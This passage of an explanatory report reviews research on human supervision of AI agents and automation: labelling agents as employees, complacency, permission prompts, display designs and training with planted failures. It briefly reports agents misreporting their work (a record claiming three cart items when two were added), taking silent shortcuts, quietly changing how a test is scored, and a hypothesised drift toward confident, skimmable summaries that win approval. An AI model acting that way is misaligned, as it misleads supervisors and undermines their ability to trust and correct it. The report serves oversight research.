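Kropp told Rogelberg that people who ask for another review are "passing the buck" and creating work for someone else. A kinder interpretation is that asking for help was usually the right choice under the experiment's rules, because the average manager had caught fewer than half of the errors. Among managers at firms with charts, the AI employee label raised the share who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. This may not reflect better judgment, because when most people should ask for help, almost anything that leads more of them to ask will raise that share.

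How much the extra reviews would help depends on the second reviewer. Suppose that the second reviewer catches 37% of the errors that the first one missed, and that managers who request a review are no better or worse at checking than those who don't. The share of errors caught in the end is then:

- "AI tool": 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37 ≈ 49%
- "AI employee": 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37 ≈ 49%

The 22 extra reviews for every 100 managers would cancel out the loss almost exactly. If the second reviewer also sees the AI employee label and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to about 45%. If the firm has no second reviewer, which is common in a small accounts department, the whole loss remains.

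This calculation assumes that the second reviewer works as hard as someone checking alone. People often put in less effort when they share a task, which is known as social loafing. The first manager faces the same temptation, because an AI agent has already reviewed the work.

### Checking circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether social loafing occurs when people work with a robot. They had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software recorded how much of each board the student uncovered and for how long.

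Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 worked in a team with Panda, an industrial robot arm, and were supposed to find any defects it had missed. Panda appeared to inspect the boards and mark defects in red before the students received them, but the researchers had prepared the marks. These covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks of pictures but left out five of the 24 in the last block.

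Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), and students in the team found 3.30 (66%). The evidence for this difference is weaker than its size suggests, because the sample was small and the result is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the team group could not do better. The researchers had predicted that the team group would do worse.

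The loss did not show up in anything else the researchers measured. Over the first three blocks, the two groups uncovered similar shares of each board and spent similar amounts of time. Both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. A firm that judged its inspectors by time spent, coverage or questionnaire answers would have missed the problem.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the team kept uncovering each board but paid less attention to what they saw. People in the AutoCAMS experiments similarly opened the readings that contradicted the aid but failed to take them in.

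Panda had no face or voice, so a machine doesn't have to look or sound human for people to miss more of its errors. But the experiment can't show that teamwork caused the loss, because students in the team also saw red marks, while people who worked alone saw none. The marks had been right 72 times in a row, so an unmarked board would look good whatever people called the robot. To isolate the effect of teamwork, researchers would have to show two groups the same marks and tell only one group that the robot was a partner.

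An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues describe, came closer to isolating the effect of teamwork. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a robot or with another person. They reported somewhat less effort when they worked with the robot, but filled as many bags and made no more mistakes.

Despite the loss, the robot was well worth using. Students working alone found about 77 of the 96 defects (80%). Panda marked 91, so a student who accepted all of its marks and found 3.3 of the five it missed would catch about 94. A firm would have reason to prefer people working without the robot only if the few defects Panda missed were far more harmful than the rest.

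### When the first inspector is a person

If people also check less after a reliable human colleague, the drop has more to do with being second in line than with machines. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with simulated mammograms. Participants had to find the letter E in visual noise and ignore the letter F. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

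In the first experiment, which had 60 people, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had found. There was no sign of loafing. People working alone found 3.6 of the nine targets in each block on average, or 40%. Two unrelated inspectors with that detection rate would together find

1 − (1 − 0.40)² = 64%

and the pairs found 71%, so having a partner didn't reduce anyone's effort.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were always correct for three blocks and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked in the last block.

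| Position | Search time per image | Unmarked targets found, out of 9 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 seconds | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 seconds | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 seconds | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people who worked alone. The differences in targets found weren't significant either. This was not social loafing by the usual definition, which compares working in a team with working alone.

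Second inspectors made false alarms significantly less often than either of the other groups, which was the clearest change. Seeing a colleague's marks may have made them more reluctant to add their own, which would be a stricter criterion in signal detection terms. A manager might similarly hesitate to query a payment that the agent has already approved.

Other experiments have found a larger effect. In one that Cymek summarizes, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the ratings of a highly reliable first inspector checked much less than people who worked alone. In another, people who proofread a document after a reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed an unreliable colleague didn't.

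The same conditions make people miss automation failures: a reliable record and, in the case of the chemicals, competing work. So the second position seems risky whether the first worker is a person, a robot arm or software.

When a firm sends an agent's work to a second reviewer, that person should look at the original documents before seeing what the first manager concluded. In Cymek's experiments, pairs found far more targets than people working alone, whether or not the second person saw the first person's findings. But blind review has worked better when people are busy.

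### Feeling less in control beside an agent that can act

Social loafing is about effort, while the related idea of diffusion of responsibility is that people feel less responsible when someone else could also act. This is the usual explanation for why bystanders in a crowd may fail to call an ambulance. *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that loafing and diffusion of responsibility may both stem from a weaker sense of control over events.

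*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) looked for this effect with a software partner called Bobby. Participants watched a circle grow on the screen and pressed a key to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone. In others, Bobby, shown as a smiling emoji, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to act in 30% of trials, and only when the circle was almost at full size.

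After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers analyzed only the trials in which the participants themselves had stopped the circle.

| | Alone | Bobby watching, unable to act | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, first experiment (123 people) | 68.7 | Not tested | 63.5 |
| Control, second experiment (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
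| Trials in which the participant acted, first experiment | 82% | Not tested | 68% |
| Trials in which the participant acted, second experiment | 83% | 83% | 66% |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, even though they had just stopped the circle themselves. When Bobby only watched, neither their sense of control nor their actions changed significantly. So the partner's power to step in mattered, and a name and a face on the screen weren't enough without it.

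Bobby sometimes acted first, leaving the person nothing to do, so the drop in how often people acted may not be direct evidence that supervisors hold back. In the first experiment, this would explain the whole drop if Bobby acted first in about one in six of the trials where the person would otherwise have acted. In the second, one in five would be enough. A program that acts in 30% of trials could easily reach either rate.

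Le and colleagues also measured the sense of agency indirectly, through people's perception of time. People tend to perceive the time between their own action and its result as shorter than it is, and many researchers treat this as a sign that they feel they caused the result. The time seemed slightly shorter when Bobby could act, which would mean a stronger sense of agency, but the evidence was weak and researchers disagree about what the measure captures. Feeling less in control may therefore be a judgment people make afterward, when asked who was in charge.

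Participants who generally attribute human qualities to machines and animals didn't report less control than others. This is weak evidence about humanlike presentation, because the questionnaire didn't ask how human Bobby seemed. In a more suggestive earlier study, *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had people stop a balloon before it burst. They felt less in control alongside a robot than alone, and a human partner had much the same effect, but an air pump didn't. People may feel that a machine shares control only if it seems to act on purpose. An AI agent that chooses which documents to request probably seems to act on purpose even without a name.

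It isn't clear that people blame a machine more when it seems more like an agent. *Who Is to Blame?* describes an experiment by Miyake and colleagues in which people played a game with a computer, a robot or a person. When they lost, they tended to put more blame on partners they thought were less able to plan and control their actions. People might therefore blame an "AI employee" less if it seemed highly capable than if it seemed less capable. But the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues assigned more accountability to the AI when it had a job, so the wording of the role may matter separately from how capable the agent seems.

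None of these studies shows that feeling less responsible makes people check less. The students who inspected boards after Panda missed more defects but felt as responsible as the others. Bobby's partners felt less in control, but their task didn't involve checking anyone's work.

### What to call the agent

Employers who present AI as a colleague often hope that staff will accept it more readily. Wiles and colleagues found little sign of this. The AI employee label raised the share of managers comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee from 58% to 69%, but it didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI tools or learn how to work with them. About 90% of the tool group already wanted to adopt them, so there was little room for an increase.

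The label didn't make managers more worried about their jobs either. Rogelberg reports that people in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about being replaced and trusted their firm's use of AI 10% less. Those figures seem to come from the survey, in which managers whose leaders call AI a teammate worried more about both. That correlation doesn't show that the label caused the worries.

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, which means giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, and keeping people responsible for oversight. This sounds like the opposite of the advice in the article by Kropp and colleagues, but a firm can do all of it for something it calls a tool. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers don't object to naming agents or putting them on charts, as long as firms manage the effect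 on everyone else. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who answers for its work, though their experiment didn't test whether this restores checking.

A first name alone is probably harmless, since no experiment here shows that it reduces checking, and it can help a manager tell two agents apart. Combining a job title with a place on the organization chart calls for more caution, especially in a firm where people already talk about AI employees. The wording in the tool condition, which told managers that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, is safer. For an invoice agent, the screen could be headed "Your payment recommendations, prepared with Invoice Tool 3" instead of "Daniel Reed has approved these invoices".

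Nobody has tested that wording separately from the rest of the label, but a firm could do so cheaply. It could give two groups of managers packets with the same planted errors, agent name and agent history, and change only the sentence about who prepared the work.

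## Choosing what the agent shows of its work

A manager can check only what the screen makes available, whatever the firm calls its agent. The screen's design matters more as people stop approving each action an agent takes, as many programmers already have. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each action. Users could remove these prompts by switching to full auto-approval, and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

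### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 chose it over 40% of the time. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

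Anthropic interprets this as a different kind of oversight, not less oversight. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People also interrupt for other reasons, though the interpretation is plausible. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32), but nobody knows how many turns needed correcting.

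Experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely the person is watching.

Software suits this style of supervision because programmers can test the code and undo many mistakes before release. A finance manager can't test an invoice the same way, and a payment is hard to reverse. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and by early January about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

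### What an approval is worth

Losing approvals matters only if people were using them to catch mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that they mostly weren't, since users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

To test this directly, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

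This is unusually direct evidence that attention falls while people supervise an AI agent, and it fell even though the agent presented itself the same way throughout. The study may overstate the problem, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Without knowing how often testers refused safe commands, we also can't tell whether they had stopped reading the prompts or had become more reluctant to refuse.

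Anthropic published these figures to defend a change to its product. Since August 14, new sessions on its individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. In this mode, a second AI model checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. This checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, although a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

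Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them but only 3% of its permission prompts. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, so the gap doesn't measure attention. But it suggests that people engage more with requests about things they have a view on. A finance manager, for example, might give more thought to one question about how to treat partial deliveries than to sixty "approve" buttons.

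So having fewer approvals doesn't necessarily mean less oversight, because many approvals involved very little oversight. It is harder to say whether people who review an agent's work after it finishes catch the problems that matter.

### Silent defects and confident supervisors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

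Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

From logs of what people typed, ran and asked the agent, the researchers worked out how far each attempt got:

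| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Faced a silent defect | 71 |
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code. The largest share of failures came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five attempts, participants had proof of the defect on the screen but didn't recognize it, like the process control operators who looked without taking in what they saw.

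This helps explain why people stayed confident. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had seen plausible code and a passing check, and most had done some checking of their own. All of this was real evidence, but it concerned parts of the code that worked. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

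Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, but gaze was a poor indicator of who was overseeing the agent well. Across all attempts, people who fixed the defect made fewer eye fixations per minute than people who didn't (147 against 167). Yet the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in their successful attempt. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones either.

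The logs were more useful. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed it and 43% when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing a defect they had already found, so not all of it could have helped them find the defect. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish good oversight from bad, so firms that measure supervisors by their activity may misjudge them.

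More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more because they are better at noticing problems. But with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

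After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement was probably due to practice, and one participant said the result made them suspect a trap. A visible failure may also have helped for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. In AutoCAMS, the effect of one early failure lasted for the whole session.

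### What each kind of display lets people check

These participants needed help seeing what their checks hadn't covered. An agent's display can offer four things, often in combination:

| Display | What the supervisor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational summary | Whether the agent's account is plausible | It repeats the agent's mistakes |
| Full record of actions | What the agent did at each step | It is too long to read |
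| Requirements and assumptions | Whether the agent understood the task and made acceptable choices | The agent may wrongly mark a requirement as met |
| Links to evidence | Whether the source supports the answer | It can't show what the agent never looked for |

Full records get long quickly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

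Checking only the answer isn't enough either, as Passi and Singh found during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed, then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the steps. An invoice agent could take a similar shortcut by copying last month's account code, which would be right until the firm bought something different.

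The laboratory's solution was to check a few informative signs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the plotted lines for the two legs should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot doesn't catch every error. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame without making the plot look wrong. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means showing the signs that would let someone recognize a failure in time. Their cases come from one laboratory and can't show how often such errors occur or how many people would catch them.

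### Stating requirements and assumptions

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several displays in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people used this standard record while running several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant asked the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The record listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

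The second study compared three shorter displays. The researchers prepared them by hand and kept the full record available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Short summary with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the reasons participants gave fit the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart clearly shows that the agent visited a sensible website, but makes it hard to notice that the agent read the wrong number there.

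In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. Participants could click on a requirement to see the relevant screenshot or text. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the standard record, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
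| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgments, with 37 of 48 correct compared with 35 of 48. The time saved on wrong answers is more promising, but its 95% confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes that possibility. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy.

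The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks beside requirements that the agent had met. The researchers filled these in from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. It might be safer to list each requirement with the evidence and no verdict, although none of these studies tried that.

Listing assumptions is probably the more useful half of the idea, because it shows the supervisor choices that a summary tends to leave out, such as whether to assume that the family lives in Washington State and qualifies for a resident price. For an invoice, "assumed that the price is per box" gives the manager something specific to question.

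### Links to the original evidence

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes software that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with its searches and filters still in place and the important parts highlighted. In one example, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park instead. The supervisor could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

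Reopening only the important pages saves a lot of reading. In 96 records of their work, agents took about 12 steps and visited five pages per task on average, but only three of those steps and two of those pages mattered for verifying the answer.

The researchers tested the software with 14 people, who each reviewed eight answers, half of them wrong. They were given a conversational answer with links to the pages visited for half of the tasks, and HANSEL for the rest. Both versions included the step-by-step record.

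| | Conversational answer with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the final answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort when the final answer was correct (out of 7) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Correct final answers | 75% | 82% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The improvements in time and effort and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy (46 correct answers out of 56, against 42 out of 56) was not.

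In this study and the third Magentic-UI study combined, participants made 83 correct judgments out of 104 with the new displays and 77 out of 104 with the older ones. If we treat every judgment as independent, the new displays improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 17. This estimate is rough because the displays differ, but it suggests that both studies could have missed a useful benefit because they were too small.

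Saving time is worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same, because a manager with sixty packets can check more of them. The rise in confidence is harmful if it makes the manager less likely to ask for a second opinion on a wrong answer.

HANSEL could also narrow what people look at. In half of the correct reviews with HANSEL, the person never opened an outside browser, compared with 5% of those with the conversational answer. The AI model that chooses the pages missed 14% of those that human annotators considered necessary. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps and didn't ask whether the steps were right.

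HANSEL can make missing evidence obvious. In a task outside the user study, an agent named the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum from its general knowledge, without finding a page to support it. HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, whereas a written summary could make it look as well researched as any other.

### How much the agent should explain

More explanation from an agent can either reduce or increase its supervisors' complacency. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on this for the US Army. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. Different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted wrong suggestions.

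In the first experiment, participants had information about events on their current route but not on the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. When the researchers added information that left the situation ambiguous, complacency rose again, performance fell and trust calibration got worse.

In the second experiment, the map also showed events on the alternative route. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous information still appeared to make people perform worse and decide faster.

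A likely explanation is that reasoning helps when it supplies a fact the supervisor lacks. When both routes were on the map, people could judge a suggestion themselves, so the agent's reasons helped less. If that is right, a firm should put the purchase order on the screen before it asks the agent for longer explanations. "The order is for 100 chairs and the receipt shows 10" is a useful explanation because the manager can act on it. A manager who can't tell whether "Vendor match: 0.83" is a good score may simply approve.

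### Whether a better display is enough

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that better displays are necessary but can't solve the problem alone. In their view, supervising AI systems weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People who no longer do the work get less practice at judging it, and explanations help only people who can still judge them. Explanations can also be wrong, or can sway people before they have formed their own opinion.

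Advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did. This supports part of the argument, because programmers who lost skill would probably fix fewer of these defects. But the comparison is between people who already differed in skill, so it doesn't show that using an agent erodes anyone's skill. The display experiments can't show it either, because they lasted about an hour and any slow loss would develop over much longer use. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

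Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads well, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They did not observe this, but the possibility gives firms a reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof that a display works.

Another AI model could do some of the reading. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that organizes an agent's record so that a monitoring model can flag decisions a person should verify, such as quietly changing how a test is scored, and point to the evidence. The software improved most results for the eight models tested. But on records of real coding sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, so a manager who read only the flagged decisions would miss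 some that mattered. The researchers scored the models' findings but did not measure how well people supervised with them.

### First-person accounts and plain records

An agent might write, "I checked the purchase order and everything matches." A plain record might read, "Purchase order opened 10:42. Order price $4,000. Invoice price $4,900." The first-person sentence seems likely to reassure a manager more, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of a fluent first-person account. HANSEL came closest because it used a conversational answer for comparison, but it changed the available evidence as well as the presentation. The Magentic-UI studies didn't vary first-person wording.

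There are some indirect reasons for concern. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The Magentic-UI participants accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable, and a well-told story can make almost any process seem reasonable. However, the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people more careful in earlier research, so first-person wording isn't always reassuring. An uncertain, rising tone of voice can have a similar effect.

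An experiment to settle the question would have to keep the facts, length and links the same and change only "I compared the prices" to "Prices compared". It would also need a version with the same facts in a table, because fluent prose may reassure people even without the word "I".

The source of the information probably matters more than its grammar. Passi and Singh warn that asking an agent to explain its actions is a poor substitute for a reliable record, since the explanation can be incomplete or false, even if it is terse. The pizza order went wrong because the agent's step-by-step record didn't match the cart. When an agent opens a document, a log entry created by the accounting system is better evidence than the agent's own report, although even the system's entry can't show that the agent read the document correctly.

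For an invoice agent, the safest arrangement is to show the original invoice and purchase order side by side, with the two prices highlighted. The agent's assumptions can go underneath, and its written summary last. If the agent has misread a price, the manager can see that the two figures differ before reading the agent's claim that everything matches.

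## Keeping supervisors engaged through training, shared control, alarms and accountability

A manager can have the invoice and the purchase order side by side on the screen and still approve the payment without comparing them. Employers try to prevent this by training supervisors, giving them back some of the work, sounding alarms or holding them accountable for the result. In judging any such measure, it helps to ask what it makes the supervisor do, what it improved, how long the improvement lasted, and how much money, time or effort it took. A button that the manager must press every ten minutes takes almost no money or effort, but pressing it doesn't require the manager to check the payment.

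### What researchers recommend most often

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019), a survey from Delft University of Technology, sorted 34 publications on drones, aircraft, power plants and other automated systems by the kind of solution they recommended. For each publication, three raters each gave one point to the kind that fitted best and half a point to any second choice, so a kind could score at most 102. The invoice examples in the table are not from the survey.

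| Kind of solution | Example for an invoice agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help the supervisor understand the automation | List the agent's assumptions | 34 |
| Automate less, or for less of the time | The manager handles some invoices by hand | 33.5 |
| Use information from the task and its surroundings | Show the delivery record beside the invoice | 32 |
| Train, reward or select supervisors | Practice with known failures | 23.5 |
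| Change how the supervisor experiences the role | The manager decides, and the agent checks in the background | 5.5 |
| Avoid the supervising role | Automate only what nobody needs to watch | 3 |

These scores count how often each kind of solution was recommended, not how well it works, and an idea can appear in many papers without much testing. The raters also skimmed the publications, and all three chose the same kind for only six of the 34. That is more agreement than chance would produce, but too little for small differences in score to mean anything. Avoiding supervision may have scored low because Cabrall and colleagues searched for work on keeping supervisors attentive, and most people who write about that have already accepted that there will be supervisors.

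So we have to learn from the experiments which measures work. Better displays cover much of the first and third kinds. The experiments below test the remaining measures that an employer is most likely to use.

### Training with real failures

Letting people see automation fail is more effective than telling them that it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students in AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, excluding one who hadn't followed the instructions.

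The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practiced with an aid that sounded an alarm and displayed a diagnosis whenever it detected a fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the others, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute round how well they had detected the faults.

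The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| | Only warned | Had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The training made a large difference at the first missed fault, but the gap had closed by the second, probably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first. Training is still worthwhile, since the first missed fault in a real plant could cause damage.

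But the training did not help participants catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

The benefit was so specific because the aid did two jobs that have to be checked in different ways. People who have seen the aid miss an alarm learn to look at the gauges when no alarm sounds. That habit doesn't help when an alarm sounds with a wrong diagnosis, because the operator then has to open the particular readings that could contradict it. The students had seen the alarm fail but had never seen a wrong diagnosis, so their experience gave them no reason to doubt the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues consider this a sensible way to trust a machine, since a fault in one function needn't mean that the others are unreliable.

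A companion experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they looked at the system no more often while the aid was silent.

The missed-alarm experiment, with 23 participants and a single wrong diagnosis, may have been too small to detect a modest benefit for diagnoses. Still, the two experiments' results are consistent with each other and support the researchers' advice to include a failure of every function in training. For example, an invoice agent reads amounts, matches vendors and decides when to ask for help. A manager who has seen it misread an amount may watch amounts closely and never check the vendor matches.

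This training takes little time, since two failures in an hour of practice were enough. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because the test was on the same day.

### Planted errors in daily work

An employer can keep showing people failures after training ends by planting errors in their normal work. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns right away whether they caught it. This feedback is meant to change how people work, whereas planted errors can also be used only to measure detection.

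Baggage searches show why this might help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) had people look for weapons in simulated X-ray images of bags. People missed a far larger share of the weapons when only 1% or 2% of bags held one than when half did, mainly because they had become more reluctant to report one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with common weapons and full feedback worked. Afterward, people remained more willing to report a weapon even while weapons were rare and feedback had stopped.

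The AutoCAMS result for the second missed fault suggests something similar, since the warned group did as well as the trained group after experiencing one failure during the work. So does the finding that programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. None of these experiments tested planting errors routinely over months.

The closest example with an AI agent is Anthropic's test. The company placed a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and paid testers mostly approved it. Each session had only one such command, so the test measured the testers' attention but can't show whether planting such commands regularly would have improved it.

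Planting errors matters most when the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a manager reviews 60 invoices a day and the agent gets 0.2% of them wrong. A real error will come up about once every eight working days. Adding one planted error a day raises the share of wrong invoices from 0.2% to about 1.8% (1.12 ÷ 61). If the agent gets 2% wrong, real errors already come up about once a day, and promptly telling the manager about the ones they missed may do as much good as planting more.

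The practice has some risks:

- A planted invoice could lead to a real payment. The payment system should block it whatever the manager decides.
- The manager may learn what planted errors look like. The planted set should include every kind of failure the agent is known to make, and should change over time.
- The agent may come to seem worse than it is. Feedback should say that the error was planted.
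- People may resent being tested, especially if their scores affect their pay.

### Giving some of the work back

Another way to keep supervisors involved is to return an automated task to them for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. As in the 1993 experiment on complacency, participants did manual tasks while watching for failures that the automation missed. In this study, the failures were in the engines.

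Participants in all groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The researchers then gave the engine task back to one group to do by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, they gave it back only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. A control group kept the automation throughout. In the 40 minutes after the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures than before.

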